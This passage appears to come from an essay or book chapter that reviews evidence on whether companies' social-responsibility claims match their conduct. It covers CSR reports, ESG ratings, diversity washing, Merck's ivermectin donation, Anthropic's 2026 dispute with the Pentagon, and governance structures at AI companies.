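The number of these companies publishing a separate report under the most common guidelines rose from 58 in 2003 to 262 in 2013, but misconduct showed no lasting decline. About 37% of the companies had at least one case of misconduct in the year after 2003 and about 38% in the year after 2013, though the figure fell to 24% in some of the years in between. Over the whole period, misconduct followed 36% of the years in which a company had published a report and 28% of the years in which it had not. Companies that published reports also had worse records beforehand. After the researchers allowed for size, industry and other differences, earlier misconduct still raised the odds of publishing a report by 6%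 to 22%, depending on how they measured it.

These figures make it hard to treat a CSR report as a sign of good conduct. Whether reporting makes conduct worse is a separate question. To estimate the effect of reporting itself, Reitmaier and colleagues predicted which companies would report from their age and the share of their stock that trades freely, assuming that neither affects misconduct directly. They estimated that reporting raises the chance of misconduct in the next year by 28 to 45 percentage points, several times the raw difference of 8 points. An effect that large is hard to believe. The assumption may well be false, because old, widely held companies probably attract more journalists, and this measure of misconduct depends on what journalists write.

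Christensen (2016) had found that companies faced fewer lawsuits over their social conduct after publishing a report. Reitmaier and colleagues suggest that reports may improve a company's image enough to deter lawsuits without improving its behaviour. But lawsuits could also be a better measure of misconduct than news coverage, since courts test allegations that newspapers may only repeat. When Reitmaier and colleagues extended their data to 2014–2018, the link between reporting and misconduct disappeared or reversed. They do not attribute this to better conduct, because by then many companies had moved to combined or compulsory reports, which their measure did not capture.

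They also studied a more specific promise, the factory safety accord that many clothing companies and retailers signed after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013. The building housed garment factories, and its collapse killed more than 1,100 people. The table gives the share of yearly observations with at least one case of misconduct for companies that signed in 2013, companies in the same industries that did not sign, and large companies in general.

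| Companies | 2000–2012 | 2014–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 signatories | 37.1% | 38.8% | +1.7 |
| 89 non-signatories in the same industries | 17.8% | 24.5% | +6.7 |
| 632 large companies | 28.1% | 20.7% | −7.4 |

Reitmaier and colleagues conclude that companies signed to greenwash their misconduct. The signatories had the worst record both before and after, but the non-signatories' record deteriorated more. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, the signatories had done worse relative to large companies in general, though the result was only weakly significant. The database also covers all of a company's conduct worldwide, so a retailer could have made its Bangladeshi factories much safer and still appear in it for underpaying staff in Europe.

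### Signed statements and advertised values

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, dropped its long-held position that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. Its new statement, which 181 chief executives initially signed, committed their companies to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared 141 listed signatories with other American companies, weighted to match the signatories in size, profitability, growth and similar respects. They took violations of federal law from a database of penalties above $5,000.

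In 2018 and 2020, the years on either side of the statement, the signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have committed some violation. The difference was 14.3 points for labour law and 10.8 points for environmental law. The gap did not narrow after the statement. The signatories also spent more on lobbying, received more government subsidies and emitted at least as much carbon as their peers. Commercial agencies nevertheless gave them better ESG ratings.

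The 59 companies that signed later, after seeing how the public reacted, were no different from companies that never signed, although the researchers warn that the group may be too small to show a real difference.

One year is a short time for a large company to change, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, though adding data for 2017 and 2021 gave the same result. The signatories may also have dealt with inspectors more than their peers did, in ways the weighting missed. Other researchers found that the signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that signing may reveal something about a company's values.

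Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2020) found that almost none of the chief executives who signed the statement had asked their boards to approve it. A board that intended to change the company's priorities would have expected to vote on the statement. Some of the chief executives may have sincerely thought that it described what their companies already did. If so, they were wrong about their own companies' records, which the chief executive of a company with 100,000 employees may know only from summaries.

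In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) examined the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 in the summer of 2011. They found that 85% had a section on corporate values, and that about 70% listed integrity and respect. Neither the number nor the prominence of these values was significantly related to a company's performance. The researchers suggest that all companies claim such values because any company can easily do so.

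Guiso and colleagues then used employee surveys from more than 1,000 American companies, which included two questions about whether managers were trustworthy and ethical. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity were 0.09 standard deviations more profitable, and their market value relative to assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher. Contented employees may give good marks on every question, so they adjusted for answers about unrelated matters, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The relation remained, but higher profits may partly explain the integrity scores, because a company that is doing well finds it easier to keep promises to its staff.

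Employees at listed companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees at similar private companies did. Guiso and colleagues think investors may be slow to recognize the value of integrity, which would tempt managers who watch the share price to neglect it. Their findings suggest that employees can tell a company's real values from its advertised ones. The ratings are weaker evidence of how a company treats outsiders, since they mostly reflect whether managers keep their word to employees.

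### Talking about diversity

Researchers can compare words and conduct more directly on diversity, because they can count both. Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diversity Washing* for nearly all listed American companies between 2008 and 2021, with 47,334 yearly observations. They counted words about diversity, equity and inclusion in each company's regulatory filings, and used online profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to estimate the share of its American employees who were women or not white.

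Over those years the number of diversity words rose about fivefold, while workforces became only slightly more diverse. Companies with more diverse workforces talked about diversity more, but workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much companies said. A company with a share of women 16 percentage points higher used less than 3.5% more diversity words.

Baker and colleagues call a company a "diversity washer" if it ranks higher for talking about diversity than for actual diversity, which by construction applies to about half the observations. These companies were more likely than the rest to be penalized for discrimination, and their language about diversity was vaguer. They still received higher ESG scores from two large agencies and attracted more money from funds that invest on ethical criteria. They had little legal reason to be careful, since American courts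 had dismissed nearly all the shareholder lawsuits over unmet diversity commitments, treating the statements as "puffery".

Comparing a company's talk about diversity with its present workforce is unfair if the company has just begun to change. Its staff reflects decades of hiring, and it may talk about diversity because it has recognised the problem. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a company that announces an ideal it does not yet meet gives employees and critics something to hold it to, so the gap may help bring about the change. An employee of the clothing retailer could take the code to the head of buying and ask why the orders are always late.

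The data on diversity offer little support for this hope, at least over a few years. The companies that talked most about diversity relative to how diverse their workforce was went on to hire fewer women and non-white people than other companies, even for junior jobs, where change is easiest. But many of the results lose statistical significance when Baker and colleagues compare each company only with itself at other times. The study therefore shows which kinds of company talk a lot, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a company that starts to talk more.

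### Why outsiders misjudge companies

Few investors or customers can check a company's conduct themselves, so many rely on ESG rating agencies. In September 2015 Volkswagen ranked first among carmakers in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, about a week before American regulators announced that the company had been cheating on emissions tests for its diesel cars. The agencies also disagree with one another. According to MIT Sloan, the average correlation between the ratings of five prominent agencies was 0.61 in an early version of a study by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon. This means that one agency's rating accounts for little more than a third of the variation in another's.

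*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examines why six ESG rating agencies disagree. Agencies can cover different subjects, weight the same subjects differently, or measure the same thing in different ways. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, and differences in weights for very little. An investor can correct for weights by choosing his own, but he can do much less when one agency judges a clothing retailer's treatment of workers by its code of conduct and another by the number of strikes at its suppliers.

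Raghunandan and Rajgopal report in other work that ESG scores rise with how much information a company volunteers and are unrelated to its record of violations or its emissions. This would explain why both the Roundtable signatories and the diversity washers earned good ratings despite poor records. Under such a system, a company can improve its score by publishing more policies, which costs much less than following them.

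A further source of error is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's judgement of unrelated ones. Berg and colleagues detected something like it in the agencies, whose overall opinion of a company seemed to affect the marks they gave it in particular categories. In *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich (2015) looked for it among the American prosecutors who negotiate companies' fines for bribing foreign officials. Customers may have good reasons to favour a company that gives to charity, for instance if they take its generosity as a sign of careful manufacture, but prosecutors have no such reason to reduce its fine for bribery.

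Hong and Liskovich found that companies with better CSR records paid smaller fines for bribery, and that differences in the bribes or in cooperation with investigators did not explain this. Prosecutors have more information than almost any other outsider, and their job is to judge the offence. If a good reputation influences them, it probably influences customers and journalists more. However, the number of bribery cases is small, and companies with good CSR records may also employ better lawyers.

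Outsiders also misjudge companies because most misconduct never comes to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much fraud stays hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, these companies had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. The researchers compared how much earlier fraud was then exposed at these companies and at others. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference shows how much fraud normal scrutiny misses.

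"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). If a company breaks even on false accounting when the chance of exposure is about one in four, then at a chance of one in three it would lose money on average, but not by much.

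A clean record is weak evidence of honesty. If 10 of 100 large companies are committing fraud and investigators catch about 3 of them, 97 companies still look clean, and about 7 of those are fraudulent. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that a company is committing fraud only from 10% to about 7%. Other misconduct, such as dumping waste at night, could go undetected even more often, since accounting fraud at least leaves records that an auditor can find.

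For now, Rajgopal, quoted by Columbia Business School, thinks the best check on unenforceable pledges is customers, who have forced changes through boycotts such as the one against Nike over child labour. But customers can act only on what they know, and the Nike boycott began after journalists and campaigners had visited the factories.

### Good works after misdeeds

In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon (2012) studied 15 years of ratings for nearly 3,000 listed companies and found that companies that did more harm also went on to do more good. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies did good simply because they were good. The pattern was stronger in industries whose misdeeds attract more public attention.

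There are three common explanations for why companies that cause harm also do good works, and each implies something different about when and where the good works appear. A company that is atoning acts after the harm and in the same area, as when a polluter cleans up the river it polluted. A company that wants to distract attention also acts afterwards, but it can choose a cheaper area, such as sponsoring an orchestra. A company that wants to protect its reputation in advance acts before it has done anything wrong, so that people will judge it more kindly when something goes wrong later.

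Kotchen and Moon's results fit both atonement and distraction. Companies that harmed community relations, the environment or human rights mostly responded with good works in the same area. Companies with poor corporate governance, such as boards that fail to control managers' pay, did little to improve it and did more good in other areas. Managers who would lose money and power from better governance evidently found it easier to give to other causes.

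Making amends in the right area does not prove that a company has a moral motive. A scandal raises the number of people watching and the reward for visible improvement, so in the decision rule v + xR ≥ c it can lead a company to act without any change in v, the value it places on the act itself. The stronger effect in closely watched industries suggests that this happens often. A scandal might also raise v if it forces directors to look at harm they had avoided seeing. One way to test for this would be to check whether the good works continue after press coverage ends.

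In *Washing Away Your Sins?*, Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal (2016) tested four explanations for why companies do good, using data on about 4,500 companies over up to 19 years. Two of them, which White (2016) describes in *What Motivates Companies to Do Good*, do not involve misconduct. Companies may do good because they have money to spare, or because it is profitable, bringing them loyal customers and better staff. The other two are penance for past harm and insurance against future harm.

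Kang and his co-authors found that good works tended to pay and that companies did use them as penance, but that these later good deeds failed to make up for the value the misconduct had destroyed. They found little support for the idea that companies use good works as insurance. Both their study and Kotchen and Moon's rely on ratings from KLD, one of the six agencies whose disagreements Berg and colleagues examined. An agency that watches a company more closely after a scandal will probably find more good deeds as well as more bad ones, and this could produce some of the pattern by itself.

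Other evidence suggests that good works can act as insurance in some circumstances. Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen (2009) studied companies' share prices after lawsuits and regulatory action against them. Companies that had previously done good for society at large lost less value. Those whose good works had benefited only their trading partners were not protected, perhaps because investors saw those works as ordinary business. Smaller fines for bribery would also be a form of insurance.

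A good reputation can also fail to protect a company. The shares of polluters with good reputations have fallen further than those of other polluters, presumably because the news was more surprising. When a company has a good reputation, people may be more willing to see a single accident as bad luck, but they may also be angrier about conduct that looks hypocritical.

### When the audience suspects the motive

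People care why a company does good, and they change their behaviour when they suspect its motives. Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz (2006) asked volunteers to judge companies with bad reputations that had supported a good cause. The support improved a company's image when the volunteers thought it sincere and damaged it when they thought it insincere. They judged companies less favourably when the companies spent more on advertising their support than on the cause. Michael Porter and Mark Kramer (2002) describe a real example, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris donated $75 million to charity in 1999 and then spent $100 million on a campaign to publicise it.

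People risk little by stating an opinion in a laboratory, so economists have also studied people at work. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier (2021) hired workers for a real task and offered to donate to charity. When they tied the donation to the workers' effort, so that the employer seemed to be using the charity to get more work out of them, the workers tried less hard. The charity would have received the same money whatever the employer's reason for giving it. The workers were apparently responding to the motive, even though this meant giving up a donation they might have valued.

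John List and Fatemeh Momeni (2021) found a different problem in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They set up a firm, hired workers for a short job and told some of them that the firm would donate to charity. Between a fifth and a quarter more of these workers shirked. Additional tests pointed to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. These workers seem to have accepted the donation as a good deed and taken some of the credit for it, so the result is not evidence that people punish insincerity. If licensing works the same way on managers, it could help explain why responsible and irresponsible conduct so often occur in the same company.

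Both experiments used short jobs for employers whom the workers hardly knew. Someone who has worked for the same company for ten years has far more evidence about its motives, so one donation would probably change their view of it less.

A company that does good for the sake of its reputation needs people to know about the deed, but telling them gives them a reason to doubt its motive. Suppose a company would gain a reputational reward worth 12 if everybody knew about its new filter and thought the company sincere. If it stays silent and only a fifth of its audience finds out, it gains 2.4. If it advertises the filter to everyone, and the advertisements make people so suspicious that the full reward falls to 2, it gains 0.4 less than it would have by staying silent, and it has also paid for the advertising. It would do better if a journalist or an environmental group told the story. Volunteers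 in the study by Yoon and her co-authors trusted news of good works more when it came from a neutral source.

A company can also avoid being thought a hypocrite by admitting its self-interest, though it gives up the larger reward for appearing selfless. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier (2003), in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, found that people objected less to a company's self-interest than to its pretending to have none. People were less sceptical of a company that admitted that supporting a good cause would also help its sales than of one that claimed to act purely for others.

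That larger reward depends on appearances, so it does not reliably go to the companies that deserve it. An uncommitted company with a skilled communications department may look more sincere than a committed one that explains itself badly. But insincerity is hard to keep up for years in front of employees, so a company that only wants to look sincere may be most convincing if it hires sincere people. A retailer that appoints a well-known labour campaigner to run its ethics department gains credibility because she would resign if the job were a sham. The threat of her resignation gives her some power over the company, but how much its factory workers gain depends on whether she can stop a late order.

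## Evidence that some companies act on moral commitment

A head of ethics who can stop a late order can change what a retailer does by acting on her beliefs. Founders, chief executives and directors have far more power to act on theirs. If their beliefs matter, companies with the same customers, laws and prices should behave differently under different leaders. Those differences would be hard to explain if companies behaved ethically only when it benefited them.

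### Leaders' own values

Alberta Di Giuli and Leonard Kostovetsky (2014), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?*, used political donations to work out which party the leaders of American companies favoured, and compared this with CSR ratings from KLD, which also supplied Kotchen and Moon's data. Companies with Democratic founders, chief executives and directors had higher ratings than companies with Republican ones. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky estimate that Democratic-leaning companies spent about $20 million more on CSR, roughly a tenth of net income. They found no sign that these companies earned the money back through higher sales, and companies whose ratings rose tended to have lower profits and share returns afterwards.

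A company that did good only for profit would not spend more on CSR because its chief executive votes Democratic. If Democratic executives tended to work for companies whose customers reward CSR, sales should have risen. A better objection is that Democrats may be more optimistic about how well CSR pays. An executive who spends $20 million in the mistaken belief that it will come back is still acting for profit. KLD's categories also include diversity and the environment, which Democrats tend to care about more, so the ratings may miss some of what Republican executives do for others.

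Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *Shaped by Their Daughters*. The sex of a chief executive's child is close to chance, and boards do not choose chief executives for having daughters. Large American companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9% higher on corporate social responsibility than the median company. The difference was largest for diversity but also appeared in ratings for the environment and the treatment of employees. Parents who want a girl may go on to have more children, so Cronqvist and Yu also checked first-born children alone, and the result held.

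There is no obvious reason why having a daughter would make CSR more profitable, so the study is good evidence that leaders' values affect CSR ratings. It is less clear that they affect conduct, because ratings are based partly on published policies. A father of daughters may have improved his company's written policies without changing much in its factories.

### Other people's money

A company's values need not be admirable just because they cost shareholders money. In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and Kelly Shue (2013) studied what happens when generosity costs the manager more. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of his company and would personally pay $50,000 to see a new concert hall in his city. Each dollar the company gives away costs him one cent, so he will have it spend up to $5 million. If he owned 10%, he would stop at $500,000.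 So a company's v, the most it would pay for an act that nobody rewards, can be very large even if the people who run it are only mildly generous.

In 2003 the United States cut its top tax rate on dividends to 15%. Suppose a chief executive who owned 1% of his company had been paying 35%. Each dollar of profit the company gave away would have cost him 0.65 cents in after-tax dividends before the cut and 0.85 cents after it. If he was willing to give up about $50,000 in dividends, the most he would have the company spend fell from about $7.7 million to $5.9 million. The cut should have mattered little to managers who owned almost no shares, or to those who owned so much that they were already spending mostly their own money. Cheng and his colleagues found that, as expected, corporate social responsibility ratings fell most at companies whose managers held moderate stakes. Ratings also grew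 more slowly at companies where shareholders had narrowly passed a proposal to supervise managers more closely.

These results count against pure profit-seeking, because managers who expected CSR to be profitable would have had no reason to cut it when their own stake in profits rose. They are weaker evidence of moral commitment. Ronald Masulis and Syed Walid Reza (2015) found in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* that companies often gave to charities connected with their own chief executives, and gave less when those executives owned more shares. Managers who gave for the social benefits would produce the same figures as managers who cared about the cause. The research is also divided, as Allen Ferrell, Hao Liang and Luc Renneboog (2016) reported in *Socially Responsible Firms* that companies whose shareholders had better control over managers did more CSR, which is hard to reconcile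 with the idea that CSR is mostly waste.

A manager's private cause helps the people who depend on a company only while that manager stays, and only if the cause happens to meet their needs. A concert hall, for example, does nothing for neighbours harmed by the company's pollution.

### Merck's free medicine

In 1987 the American drug company Merck promised to give ivermectin to everyone who needed it to treat river blindness, for as long as they needed it. Parasitic worms cause the disease and blackflies spread it, mostly in poor parts of Africa. Merck already sold ivermectin very profitably as a medicine for animals. Its chief executive, Roy Vagelos, had looked for a government or aid agency to buy the human version but found none. Merck has kept the promise for nearly forty years, including the decades since Vagelos retired in 1994.

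The donation cost Merck less than it appears. The patients could not have paid, so the company lost no sales and bore mainly the cost of making and shipping the tablets, which it could partly recover in tax. *Fortune* ranked Merck as America's most admired company for seven consecutive years around that time, and Vagelos later said the donation had helped it recruit scientists. Because the donation cost Merck little and greatly improved its reputation, the lower limit on v is close to zero or below it.

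The best sign of Merck's commitment is that it continued the programme after the praise had faded, although by then ending it would have caused a scandal. Merck did not behave as well with every product. It kept its painkiller Vioxx on the market until 2004 despite earlier signs that the drug harmed the heart, and agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

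Anthropic, the developer of Claude, entered a much more costly dispute in 2026 with the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor technically prevent it, as the judge recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

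In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

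On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

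Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Public reaction favoured Anthropic. That Saturday, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% the same day, according to the Associated Press article *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

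OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome, but admitted that it should not have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy." According to Axios, the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it refused Anthropic. Amodei told his staff OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". If OpenAI's limits were as strong as Anthropic's, a company could have protected the public and kept the contract, and Anthropic's refusal achieved less than its admirers thought. But it would then be harder to explain the Pentagon's harsh treatment of Anthropic as a defence of unrestricted use.

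#### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives." Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defended the label the day after a federal judge ruled against it in August. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses of it.

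This objection resembles Friedman's complaint that executives who pursue social goals take over the work of elected government. It deserves an answer even from people who share Amodei's worries, because a different company might hold worse principles just as firmly. The usual reply is that refusing to sell something is not governing. Anthropic had offered to leave, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The reply is weaker if a supplier's limits are built into a model that soldiers already depend on.

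#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its lawyers had also dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military installed it, and relied instead on the danger of a tampered update. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

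On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail was "deeply sobering" (Reuters, in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, since the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceit and subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces limits that the government dislikes.

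As a result, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic remain blocked, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. By September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

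#### What Anthropic knew when it refused

The refusal is evidence of commitment only to the extent that Anthropic expected to lose from it. On 26 February the company knew that it would probably lose the agreement worth up to $200 million. It also knew of the threatened label, which Hegseth had spelled out two days earlier and Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) mentioned that morning. The company later told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The lawsuit gave it a reason to overestimate the loss, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

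Nobody outside Anthropic knows how seriously its executives took the threat. Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, which is nearly the opposite of a supply chain risk, so they may have suspected a bluff. If they expected to lose $100 million of profit on the agreement and saw a 30% chance of losing another $1 billion through the label, the expected cost of refusing was $400 million. Since a company's v is at least its cost minus its reputational reward, the refusal would then show a commitment worth at least $400 million, less whatever they expected to gain in reputation.

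Anthropic could hardly have predicted the size of the gain, since Claude had never before passed ChatGPT in phone downloads. Daily sign-ups had tripled since November, according to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026), so some of the growth came before the refusal. Businesses reacted differently from the public. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, alarmed about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars moved a government project to a rival model.

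Anthropic did have a reputation to lose, however. It had presented itself from the start as the developer that took safety most seriously, and many of its staff had joined for that reason. If it had given in publicly, some of them might have left, and rivals could easily have countered its safety claims. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. The potential loss from giving in belongs in R, and it may have been large.

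Anthropic had applied the same two limits throughout the military's use of Claude, when few outsiders knew of them, and Amodei defended them in private emails before newspapers reported the dispute. A company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to insist on them then, unless it expected the emails to become public.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance is better evidence of moral commitment than its limit on weapons. A company might refuse to let an unreliable product control weapons because a fatal error would ruin its name. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that such models are too error-prone for weapons, but she gives Anthropic half the blame for the situation because, in her view, it had exaggerated what they could do. The limit on surveillance is harder to explain by prudence, since Claude might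 do the job well and the people under surveillance might never find out. Semafor's technology editor objected that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon was already illegal, in which case the clause would have added little protection. Anthropic answered that lawful methods become far more intrusive when AI can apply them to everyone.

The dispute is better evidence of commitment than the Tylenol recall, because Johnson & Johnson was saving a valuable brand, while Anthropic defied its most powerful customer with no assurance that anyone else would make up the loss. But the commitment was narrow. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, and it kept negotiating after the label took effect. The refusal also depended heavily on Amodei, and a successor facing the same deadline might have signed.

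### Rules that outlast their authors

Founders who worry about their successors can try to write their values into a company's ownership or legal form. These arrangements differ mainly in who can undo them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Holders of a majority of the shares |
| Danish foundation-owned company | The foundation, through its votes | The foundation's board, with approval from a state authority |
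| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise |
| Anthropic, 2026 filing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority | Shareholders, by a large enough majority |

A benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company affects, alongside shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, this status makes it hard for shareholders to sue directors for spending money on principle. But it does little to make unwilling directors do so. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the neighbours of a polluting benefit corporation cannot use the benefit corporation law against it. Since 2020, a simple majority of shares has been enough to give up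 the status, down from two-thirds.

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, shows how such a commitment can lapse. It held a private certificate of good conduct whose issuer wanted certified companies to become benefit corporations. In 2017 investors pressed Etsy for higher profits, and its board replaced the chief executive. Later that year Etsy gave up the certificate rather than change its legal form.

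Foundation ownership is harder to undo. In Denmark, charitable foundations hold most of the votes in several large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, so no investor can buy control. The foundation cannot rewrite its founder's charter without official approval. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that such Danish companies had better reputations, paid their staff more and kept them longer than comparable companies. Founders who give their companies to charity may have run them unusually well to begin with, which would explain some of the difference. The findings are also weak evidence of how such companies treat outsiders. Foundation ownership does not prevent misconduct lower down in the company either. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over how it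 had promoted a weight-loss drug.

OpenAI's history suggests that legal control of a company can be weaker than it looks. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and the board reinstated him within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its engineers, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price.

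In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about a quarter of the company, which is now a public benefit corporation, and has appointed its directors. An outside official who can object to changes adds real oversight, because the official's income does not depend on the company. But most of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, so the directors are largely supervising themselves.

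Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a further safeguard called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Fortune* described the arrangement in October 2026, after the company filed to go public. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they do not grow richer when it puts profit first. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. It loses that control if fewer than three co-founders remain in it for 90 days.

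The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision carries over to the listed company, the founders' votes could supply much of the supermajority. The trust would then be good protection against outside investors but not against the founders.

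Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their votes. Afterwards they would bear much less of the cost of a decision like the one the company made in February 2026, so they would find such a decision easier to make. By Cheng, Hong and Shue's reasoning, they would also find it easier to spend the company's money on causes that only they care about, and the new shareholders could do almost nothing to stop them.

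## Industry self-regulation before AI: where it worked and where it failed

A trust or a charitable foundation can bind one company to a standard, but it leaves the company's competitors free to undercut it. Industries have therefore often tried to regulate themselves together, usually through a trade association that writes a code of conduct for its members. Critics of such codes tend to start from the motives of the companies behind them. Set out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

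1. Companies keep a standard only as far as other people see breaches and punish them.
2. Self-regulation leaves the seeing and the punishing to those who gain from the breach.
3. Self-regulation therefore fails wherever the standard conflicts with profit.

### From motive to regulation

The claim that companies keep standards only when observed is too strong if applied to every company. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is fairly good evidence of an exception, and a company's conduct seems to depend partly on what its leaders care about. But a few exceptions don't defeat the argument. If nine paint manufacturers treat their waste on principle and a tenth pours it into the river, the river is still dirty, and the tenth can undersell the others until some of them do the same.

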